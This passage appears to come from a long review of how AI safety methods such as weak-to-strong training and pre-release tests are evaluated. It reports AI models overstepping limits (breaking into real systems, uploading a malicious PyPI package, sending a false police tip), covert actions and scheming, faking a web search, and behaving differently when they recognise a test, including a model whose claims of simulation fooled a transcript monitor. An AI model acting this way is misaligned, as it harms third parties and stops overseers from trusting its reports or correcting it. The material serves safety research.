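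On LIAR, only ensembles of PCA probes tracked a statement's accuracy more closely than its political leaning. They failed the equivalent test on the news comments, and no method did reliably well on all three difficulties. An ensemble that relies on consensus can't help much if most of its probes have found the same wrong concept. Weighting probes by their performance on the easy task can also fail, because a probe's record on statements about numbers doesn't show whether it would follow a professor.

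The study didn't test weak-to-strong fine-tuning. Canavan and colleagues point out that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to the techniques they tested, so these methods may share some of the same weaknesses. But a supervisor's labels carry information about which concept people want, which could protect a student from some of these errors. Other studies have tested weak-to-strong training directly.

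### When the supervisor and the student learn from different data

A weak supervisor may have learned its task from cases unlike the ones it later labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* finds that under such shifts, ordinary weak-to-strong training often leaves the student less accurate than its supervisors. The paper's remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. In tests on images, text and human preferences, RAVEN outperformed the alternatives by over 30% on shifted data and at least matched them on familiar data.

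RAVEN also gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors, though this can't correct mistakes that they all share.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out one way in which a shift can cancel the student's advantage. In most photographs, cows stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. A cow in a desert belongs to the minority for which the shortcut fails. Let ℓ be the share of minority cases in the data that the supervisor learned from, u their share in the data it labels for the student, and t their share in the test. In the simplest case, the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of labels. Their errors are then proportional to

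$$\text{supervisor: } p + m(t-\ell)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + m(u-\ell)^2$$

Here m measures how sharply the background separates the two groups, and p, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the supervisor's representation of the background is.

With p = 2, m = 20, ℓ = 0.4 and t = 0.5, the supervisor's error is 2.2. If the student's data has the same share of minority cases as the supervisor's (u = 0.4), the student's error is 1. The student's error rises to 2.8, higher than the supervisor's, if that share is 0.1. More labels won't help, because the formula already applies to the case where labels are plentiful.

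Experiments on four image datasets followed the same pattern. When the supervisor had learned from biased data, in which minority cases made up 5% or less, giving the student more balanced data reduced its advantage. A developer might expect the opposite, since balanced data usually makes a model rely less on shortcuts.

Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises disagreement with the supervisor's labels less harshly. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the minority cases. It improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset.

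A developer who knew which feature was misleading could instead match the two shares directly, but there may be nobody who knows this for a task that exceeds human judgement. The shares are also likely to differ on such a task, because people learn from cases they can check and would be labelling cases they can't.

A student can keep its advantage on unfamiliar data. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a Pythia model with 14 million parameters supervise one with 410 million. The task was to judge the sentiment of sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English. The supervisor, which they had trained to cope with such changes, scored 72%. The student scored 75% without such training.

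Other properties carried over less easily. The student treated men and women more equally than its supervisor did only when Pawelczyk and colleagues trained both models for fairness. Privacy was worse in the student than in the supervisor even when they trained both models to protect it. Attempts to extract memorised emails recovered 26% of the text from the student and 14% from the supervisor, probably because larger models memorise more. The models were very small, but the results show why a gain in accuracy isn't evidence of a gain in other properties.

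### When training has two aims

Developers usually want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, but these aims can conflict. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied how such a conflict affects a student model. They used models from the GPT-2 and OPT families, and later Mistral and Llama models.

Yang and colleagues used a weak supervisor to teach a student to prefer harmless replies. They then trained another copy of the student with a competing aim as well, either by directly rewarding harmful choices or by adding examples of helpful replies. The competing aim made the student get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right, and the researchers wanted to know whether the supervisor could notice these new errors.

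They counted a question as known to a model if a version of that model trained on correct answers gave the right answer at least 75% confidence. Their "deception score" is the share of the new errors that fall on questions the strong model knew and the weak one didn't. If the competing aim causes 100 new errors and 30 of them are on such questions, the score is 0.3. When the models were judging pairs of replies, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest supervisor. The scores rose as the gap in capability grew, and they rose faster than the share of questions that only the strong model knew.

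Yang and colleagues suspect that stronger models are more prone to deceive their supervisors, but the experiments don't establish that a student was trying to mislead anyone. Uncertain labels may be a simpler explanation. If the supervisor is unsure about a question, its label is close to 50% and pulls the student only weakly towards the harmless reply, so even a modest competing aim can change the answer. Larger models could then make more of these errors without intending to deceive. For a version of the experiment with no competing aim, the researchers say they can't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels.

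They tried two remedies. Training only on labels that were confident and correct didn't lower the score. This result also fits the simpler explanation, because the filtering leaves the student with no labels to counter the competing aim on questions its supervisor doesn't understand. Putting an intermediate model between supervisor and student lowered the score, but it remained well above zero.

Whatever the cause, a supervisor that can check only the questions it understands would overestimate such a student. Suppose the supervisor can judge 500 of 1,000 answers and finds 10 errors among them. It might expect about 10 more among the other 500, but there could be 40.

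In a follow-up, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for similar errors under other kinds of training. They tested four ways of training Llama models on two datasets of human preferences. They counted the errors in which the student gave the preferred reply a score below 0.25 while the supervisor was unsure, with a score between 0.25 and 0.75. These made up between 0.2% and 45.7% of the student's errors. The highest figure came from using reinforcement learning to train both models, but the same procedure gave only 7.3% on the other dataset.

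Such errors tended to be more common when the student's confidence varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight combinations. On one dataset, however, the student with the most variable confidence made them less than half as often as another student. Osooli and colleagues suggest that variation in confidence could give early warning of the errors, but they call the evidence exploratory. They haven't shown that acting on the warning reduces the errors, and counting the errors still requires human labels.

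### What a pass or a failure shows

One failure is enough to show that a method is fragile. But a failure in a test doesn't show how often the method will fail in use, because the researchers may have made the misleading feature stronger or more common than it would be in practice.

A pass is harder to interpret, because it covers only the difficulties that someone thought to include.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found a good example of how passing a test can mislead. They built 69 tests in which a reward model learns to judge replies to one kind of instruction and then has to judge replies to another kind. A Llama model trained on Python programming instructions was 84% accurate on questions about American history, so it seemed to have learned the general idea of following instructions.

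More carefully designed examples showed otherwise. One instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions a $100 reward for using them. Reward models often got such questions wrong. They tended to prefer replies that resembled ordinary internet text, in which people usually try to get the reward. In most of the earlier tests, the reply that followed the instruction also looked more natural, so the models could score well without learning the intended concept. On six of the 15 hardest tests, even the better training methods scored close to chance or below it.

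Clymer and colleagues compare their tests to wind tunnels, which engineers use to predict how aircraft parts will behave in flight. If developers can control how a model generalises across many artificial changes, they are more likely to manage it when the stakes are higher. That seems right, but engineers have been able to check wind tunnel results against real flights many times, and developers can't do the same for tasks on which nobody can tell whether the model succeeded.

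### Failures that nobody notices

A method may therefore pass its tests but fail in use without anyone noticing. *Three Concrete Challenges* calls this a silent failure. Its example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could check the method's verdicts on real cases, so its weakness might stay hidden until it failed catastrophically.

Two monitors might each check 10,000 command sequences, 20 of them malicious, and flag 100, with the first catching 18 of the malicious sequences and the second catching 2. An expert who can recognise malware would see the difference by examining the flagged sequences. But if the malicious sequences were too subtle for any expert to recognise, the two lists would look equally plausible, and the 18 attacks that the second monitor missed would look like ordinary work.

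The method's own output may give no warning either. When bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal answers as correct, its labels were confident and followed a clear pattern. A user who didn't know that the questions had no correct answer could easily have mistaken this for success.

### Choosing the difficulties

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on datasets that capture the challenges of their most important uses. For a model that reviews million-line programs for safety, a tester could begin by listing how the real job differs from an ordinary benchmark:

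- The code may contain comments from a senior engineer saying that it is safe.
- Nearly all the programs available for training will be harmless.
- Some questions, such as whether a risk is acceptable, may have no agreed answer.
- The supervisor will have learned from short programs, and the student will review long ones.
- The developers may also reward the student for approving code quickly.

The tester could then plant known faults in programs that experts understand and add these features one at a time. Adding them together would also be worthwhile, because they can interact. For example, Canavan and colleagues suggest rebalancing a lopsided dataset using rough labels from a simple classifier. They warn that the other difficulties could spoil this, and a reassuring comment would do so if it fooled the classifier.

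A difficulty also has to be strong enough to affect the methods being tested. Changing the tense of a solution hardly affected most methods, so passing that test is little evidence of robustness. At the other extreme, a task might be impossible for the model however well it was trained. Testing a version of the model trained on correct answers would reveal this, as the supervised probe did for the political opinions.

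Developers who improve a method until it passes a test will need another test they haven't used. For this, Chen and colleagues used hidden benchmarks with the same cause of failure in a different setting. For hallucination they used a different dataset, and for power-seeking they held back some of the games in a benchmark. For prompt injection, in which the text a model reads contains hostile instructions, they changed the format so that the model acted as an agent.

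For the program reviewer, developers might tune the method on programs with falsely reassuring comments from the engineer, and hold back programs with a falsely reassuring test report. A reviewer that has only learned to ignore comments would fail on the held-back programs. Both sets involve false reassurance, though, so they would miss other kinds of weakness. It would help if people who didn't design the method chose some of the difficulties, since its designers will probably think first of the problems they have already tried to solve.

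## Observation in use, rare failures and systems that recognise a test

A deployed system encounters situations that no tester thought of, so developers can learn from watching it and counting its failures. If failures are rare, though, they have to watch for a very long time before seeing none is good evidence that the system is reliable.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound for large n is

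$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 10,000 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures in ten million uses. Getting the bound down to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. (The bound isn't an estimate, and the true rate could be far lower.)

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from their work at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

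The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If an observer notices only a share s of them, the bound rises to 3/(sn), so an observer who catches one failure in ten needs ten times as many clean trials for the same bound. On a task that nobody can judge, s is unknown and could be close to zero, so a million uses without a complaint might mean only that nobody could see what was wrong.

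### What an average leaves out

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is an average over test questions, so a rare but serious error hardly affects it. In the first example of PGR, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. Suppose this student reviews programs, and a second student gives the same verdicts except that it approves one more disastrous program in every 10,000. The second student's accuracy is 74.99% instead of 75%, and its PGR is 0.7495 instead of 0.75. A test of ordinary size would not distinguish the two students, and neither would the production trial of the automated researchers' method, which scored preferences about helpful replies.

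An average can also improve a great deal while the errors that matter most remain. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research, a safety lab, on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers trained two models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

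That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, but OpenAI says that rare, serious failures remained. At a rate of 0.4%, ten million uses would include 40,000 covert actions. Ordinary use would probably have fewer, because the researchers built the tests to provoke this behaviour. The percentage doesn't show whether the remaining cases were milder or worse than the ones the training removed.

### Trials that aren't independent

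The 3/n rule gives too low a bound when trials share a cause. Suppose 10,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios with 100 runs of each, and the outcome depends entirely on the scenario. Only 100 of the trials are then independent, so observing no failures gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, rather than 0.03%.

Something similar happened in a cybersecurity exercise that Anthropic described in September 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. The exercise should have been cut off from the internet but wasn't, and in all four runs the model attacked the same real company, which had a similar name. Counting these as four separate failures would overstate the evidence, as would counting four clean runs of a harmless exercise as four separate signs that the model was safe.

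Trials from one period may also be a poor sample of the next. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the rate of a typical kind varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and its successor. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but users and their requests change too.

The most troublesome shared cause is a condition that the trials never include. If a system fails only when a task is impossible as specified, testing it on three million achievable tasks gives no bound on how often it fails at impossible ones.

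### Learning from failures

In ordinary use, developers can tolerate this uncertainty because they find out about mistakes. A user complains about a bad answer, and the developers find others like it and train the next version to do better. Christiano's argument about retraining doesn't cover high-stakes cases, where this process may start only after the harm has happened.

Some researchers still think steady correction will be enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would work, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. New models are very expensive and improve gradually, so he doesn't expect any one of them to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, similarly argues that developers can improve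 their safeguards step by step along with their models.

The main reply is that the last step is fundamentally different from the earlier ones, and Leike accepts part of it. He told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expect the serious difficulty to begin when models become superhuman. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks problems are especially likely when systems become more powerful than people, because they can then do many more things, including deceiving people about what they have done.

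As long as people can recognise a model's failures, developers can correct them and learn from each generation of models. If a model is more capable than every judge, reports of errors may become rarer just because fewer people can spot them, which would look like progress from outside. In parts of mathematics, where models already surpass people, a proof checker can supply the correction that a human judge can't, but nothing similar exists for safety assessments.

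### What surfaced in 2026, and how late

Anthropic's reports from 2026 show how long failures can go unnoticed, even when people who saw them would recognise them at once. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms they shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions on data and on one of their own web tools. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

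In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and came to a page about an unsolved homicide. It sent the Philadelphia police a tip saying the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

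The incidents Anthropic had described in September were more serious. In four cases, models were doing cybersecurity exercises when they broke into real systems, after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it |
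|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August |
| The earliest of the other three break-ins | April | Late July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip | 18 July | 28 September |

These events took place in evaluations or internal work, not while customers were using the models, and Anthropic had the transcripts all along. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

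Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a group that included the January incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the four known incidents again and no others as bad.

Anthropic also checked which of its automatic monitors would have caught the break-ins. One that reads transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about half when the researchers removed the model's reasoning. An observer can therefore notice very few failures, even when the act is as blatant as uploading malware. A subtle mistake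 in a safety assessment would be much harder to spot.

Some of this supports the case for steady correction. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. The company also concluded that removing certain alignment exercises from Mythos 5's training had been a mistake, and it has since expanded them. It can now act sooner, too, using a classifier described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, then alerts a person. High-stakes cases need this kind of observation, although the classifier can block only what it detects.

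But Anthropic's testing before it released these models had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that was impossible to complete within the exercise's limits and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It doesn't know how often such conditions occur in ordinary use. If they occur once in a million tasks, a model that does severe harm in 82% of those cases would almost certainly do none in 10,000 randomly chosen tasks.

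### Systems that recognise a test

The 82% figure is hard to interpret because the exercise can't show whether the models would have behaved better if they had thought the situation was real. In every run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation.

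Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 89% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

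These scores depend on the mix of transcripts. Transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge, so a different mix can change which model seems most aware. The method also assumes that models answer honestly when asked, which nobody has tested.

Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report that accompanied the model. It records that the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, Williams and colleagues measured both kinds of awareness in GPT-5.2:

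| What they measured | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, called it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasoned about how people were overseeing it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". The model also misclassified some real conversations as tests, including ones in which users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

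A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real traffic, but warns that silence isn't evidence of unawareness. A low score on one measure of awareness isn't conclusive either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six such measures in open models and finds that their results are barely correlated.

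### From test results to behaviour in use

Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests. It fails at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b when it doesn't. The tests then measure

$$ra + (1-r)b$$

In real use, where the model seldom suspects a test, its failure rate is close to b. If r is 0.9, a is zero and b is 1%, the measured failure rate in tests is 0.1%, a tenth of the real one. The effect on rare failures is worse. If the model recognises 99% of its tests and passes all 10,000, only about 100 of them give information about b, so the upper bound on b is about 3% rather than the 0.03% given by the simple rule. If the model recognises every test, no amount of testing can bound b.

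This matters only if a and b differ, and there is some evidence that they do. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering the activations associated with test awareness also changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, and a developer can't correct for the effect without knowing its direction. The Anthropic exercise suggests that a model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is at stake. OpenAI describes another possibility, in which a model correctly recognises an alignment test containing dangerous instructions but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience. In some scenarios, the model's reasoning about its situation became so elaborate that the researchers couldn't say whether it thought it was in a test.

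Test recognition also matters for weak-to-strong training. The experiments treat a student's answers as evidence of what it has learned from the labels. But a student could recognise the test and give the answers it predicts its developers want. It could then match the labels, or improve on them, and still behave differently in use.

### What realistic tests can restore

Testers can try to remove the clues that let a model recognise a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this for programming agents in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They simulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as if Anthropic's researchers were using it, and gave it ordinary tasks taken from real sessions at the UK AI Security Institute. They then asked three Claude models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

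The tasks that mattered most for safety gave the simulated agent an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Every model still rated these sessions as more test-like than real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the three models or by GPT-5, which they also tested. They acknowledge that they might have missed a model inclined to sabotage if it held back whenever it thought it might be caught.

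Souly and colleagues think some of this recognition may be unavoidable, because it comes from the task and not from flaws in the simulation. Developers probably don't yet give models such high-stakes work, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test when it is given some. The researchers add that this needn't invalidate a test if the same tasks come up in real use, since the model would be just as suspicious there. That argument works well for ordinary programming but is less helpful for a model's first high-stakes job, because there is no record of real use to compare with the test.

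In OpenAI's approach, Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. Another model then checks these replies for misbehaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release. On all three measures of test awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, much closer than the traditional tests were.

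When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its estimates of the rate were generally within a factor of two to five, but for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which OpenAI expects to reduce.

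An agent that changes files or sends requests is harder to simulate, because giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate those systems' responses, giving it copies of the relevant code and records of past responses, among other aids. A GPT-5.4 judge couldn't distinguish the resulting sessions from real ones, mistaking the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time.

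Realism doesn't solve the problem of judging the results. In OpenAI's study, another model decides whether each reply is misbehaviour, often by reading the first model's reasoning. Such a judge can detect a faked web search, but on a task that exceeds every judge's ability, nobody could tell which outputs were failures, even if the simulation reproduced the real conditions perfectly.

Rare failures also remain difficult, although Williams and colleagues suggest concentrating tests on the cases where failure is most likely and then correcting for the uneven sample. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 lets the model change a live system, and serious failures can happen only in those. If the model gets through 3,000 of them without a failure, its failure rate there is at most about 0.1%, or one in a million across all conversations. Random sampling would need three million conversations to show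 the same. But this method depends on knowing where serious failures can happen, and before the break-ins Anthropic hadn't thought to test an impossible exercise on a network that might be real.

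## Adding up the evidence before relying on a system

Suppose an AI model that reviews million-line programs has a high PGR on short programs. It also finds most of the faults that testers plant, shows nothing suspicious in its activations, and has worked for a month without a known failure. No single result would be enough to justify relying on the model, but a developer might hope that together they are, because an unsafe system would have had to pass every check.

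Engineers of safety-critical software sometimes combine different kinds of evidence to support a safety claim. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyses a two-legged argument that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The first leg is a series of tests without a failure, which depends on an oracle to decide whether each output is right. The second is a formal verification that the software meets its specification, which helps only if the specification is correct. In one plausible case, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level.

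If each of two lines of evidence alone justifies 90% confidence and their failures are independent, the remaining doubt is 10% of 10%, or 1%. Littlewood and Wright are sceptical of this calculation, because a mistake in the specification makes a mistake more likely in the oracle used to judge test results. If the two lines always fail together, the doubt stays at 10%.

Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favourable. For example, two very demanding tests might use the same marking software. When the software works, a safe system passes each test 40% of the time and an unsafe one 5% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that the software is broken and passes everything. If the system is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, one pass raises the probability that it is safe to 76%. A second pass lowers it to 70%, because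 two passes on such hard tests make it more likely that the software is broken. They take no position on how often this happens when real experts judge real systems.

### Ten reassuring studies

Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI safety research. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do.

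Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose each study comes out reassuring with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it isn't. One reassuring study then favours safety by 3 to 1, and ten independent ones favour it by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. Now suppose there is a probability q that the shared assumption is false, and that each study would then be reassuring 90% of the time whether or not the system is safe. With n reassuring studies, the ratio in favour of safety is

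$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)/3^n}$$

If q is 10%, the ratio can never exceed 10 to 1:

| Reassuring studies | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 81 | 9 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10.0 |

A developer who started with even odds and treated the ten studies as independent would put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000, when the right answer is about 1 in 11. The developer can make this error even if none of the studies contains a mistake.

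Another hundred studies of the same kind would make almost no difference, whereas halving the chance that the assumption is false would double the ratio to 20 to 1. Using studies that rely on different assumptions would help more. If five of the ten studies relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 10% chance of being false, the ratio would be about 93 to 1. But a further 5% chance of a problem that undermines both groups would lower the ratio to about 17 to 1.

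Experiments with held-back answers, stress tests and simulated use all treat behaviour in a test as a guide to behaviour elsewhere, so a model that recognises tests could undermine all three at once. Evidence from activations is less exposed to this problem, but researchers often validate the tools they use to read activations on planted flaws, which may not resemble flaws that arise naturally.

In practice, nobody knows q. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, but others aren't. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, the arguments in every paper that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

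Assessors can at least write their assumptions down. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, the diagrams of probabilities that Littlewood and Wright used. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* offers different ways of combining confidence, depending on how independent the claims are. These methods prevent some careless multiplication of probabilities, but they can't supply the probability that a new theory of AI behaviour is wrong.

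An assessor could instead rely on a few key papers, which means trusting whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score the new studies on how well another agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. People could then read everything that mattered. But if the original conclusions shared an error, studies that scored well would probably reproduce it.

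### Mistakes that nobody intended

The safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues discuss is part of a plan for handing research over to AI in stages. People first confirm that Agent 0 isn't scheming. Agent 0 then helps them produce the evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 helps with Agent 2, and so on. Each assessment has to show that the next agent is safe and, if that agent will also do safety research, that people will be able to judge its research well enough for the following assessment.

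Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the plan could fail because an assessment looks convincing but is wrong, even though no system meant any harm. They set aside the cases where an agent sabotages the work or where nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe. In the second of these, the developers would at least know that they had failed.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an agent's mistakes may be harder to find. Training for human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss, and agents with the same weights and training data are likely to repeat one another's mistakes. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. This mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer might not think to look for it. Agents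 also produce far more work than people can check carefully, and they may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

A flawed measure could do more damage than a flawed result. People currently define measures such as PGR, and agents try to score higher on them. If agents also defined the measures, a mistake in one would affect all later work that used it as a target.

It seems likely that people will, to some extent, notice that AI research is unreliable and give it less weight, which would lead to a lot of wasted research rather than false confidence. But discounting each study separately doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. Suppose a cautious assessor treats each of the ten studies as favouring safety by only 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Multiplying the ten ratios still gives about 58 to 1 in favour of safety, when the right figure is 10 to 1. With 100 studies,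 the assessor would be practically certain that the system is safe.

Another reply is to automate only what benchmarks can measure. Chen and colleagues chose their ten alignment failures partly because the success of a fix can be measured with a benchmark instead of judged by a fallible person. This avoids much of the difficulty for each fix, but somebody still has to decide what ten successful fixes imply about a new system, and there is no benchmark for that.

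### Why a training proxy is hard to validate

Developers could try to train agents to make this kind of judgement well. Since they can't mark the real task reliably, they would have to use a proxy, a related task that they can mark. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Its developers might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then check its predictions by running the tests.

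Predicting the results of honesty experiments and designing those experiments look like similar tasks, but an agent that predicts well may have learned either a lot about what makes models honest or only what the existing tests measure. If those tests all miss one kind of dishonesty, the agent could predict every result perfectly and still be unable to design an experiment that would catch it. To find out whether it can design one, the developers would have to judge the agent's own experiments, and they needed prediction as a proxy because they couldn't do that reliably.

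Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn to predict how training on one task affects performance on another, so that they wouldn't need to mark the real task, or get better at marking it. The team is less worried that an agent will lose skill when it moves from training to real use, because developers can keep training it on new data.

Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei as an example of the view that training on more and more tasks, mostly checkable ones, will improve performance on the rest. Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but this is weak evidence that skill carries over to tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train for it directly.

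The second option is to return to scalable oversight. A debate or a decomposition could break the question "Is the next agent safe?" into smaller ones, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the real one. Experts may disagree about the smaller questions too, but the method is still useful if those questions are easier than the original. Combining the answers is harder. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, in which the conclusion holds if every step does. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that share sources of uncertainty, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that combines them satisfactorily.

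### From small gaps to large ones

Developers could measure performance on a series of easier tasks and extend the trend to the real one, instead of marking the real one directly. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can mark only the first two. Developers train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well on level 3.

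The evidence is good only if the step from level 2 to level 3 resembles the step before it. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor would have to keep making the same kinds of mistakes, and the truth would have to remain as salient to the student, relative to the supervisor's beliefs, as it was before. The student would also have to behave the same way in tests and in real work. Each of these could change as models improve, especially the last. Even the direction of the trend depends on the task, since PGR rose with student size on language tasks and fell in chess.

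The extrapolation also depends on the choice of curve. Suppose PGR is 0.80, 0.72 and 0.65 when the gap in capability is one, two and three units. A straight line and a curve that falls by 10% per unit both fit these figures to within 0.01. At a gap of ten units, the line predicts a PGR of about 0.13 and the curve about 0.31.

The methods found by Chen and colleagues' agents carried over to larger models. But a larger model doesn't necessarily mean a larger gap between supervisor and student, and benchmarks could still measure the larger models' behaviour.

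Engels and colleagues modelled one way a trend can stop. In their model, skill at a game is flat below some minimum level of general capability, then rises in a straight line, then levels off. For example, two players who have mastered noughts and crosses will always draw, even if one of them becomes much cleverer. Their estimates for systems 400 points above the overseer assume that neither the overseer's skill nor the system's has levelled off. If the overseer's skill levelled off first, those estimates would be too optimistic.

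Moving up in small steps avoids one long extrapolation, because each model that passes its check helps to check the next. In Engels and colleagues' framework, the chance that the whole sequence succeeds is

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_j - G_j)/400}}$$

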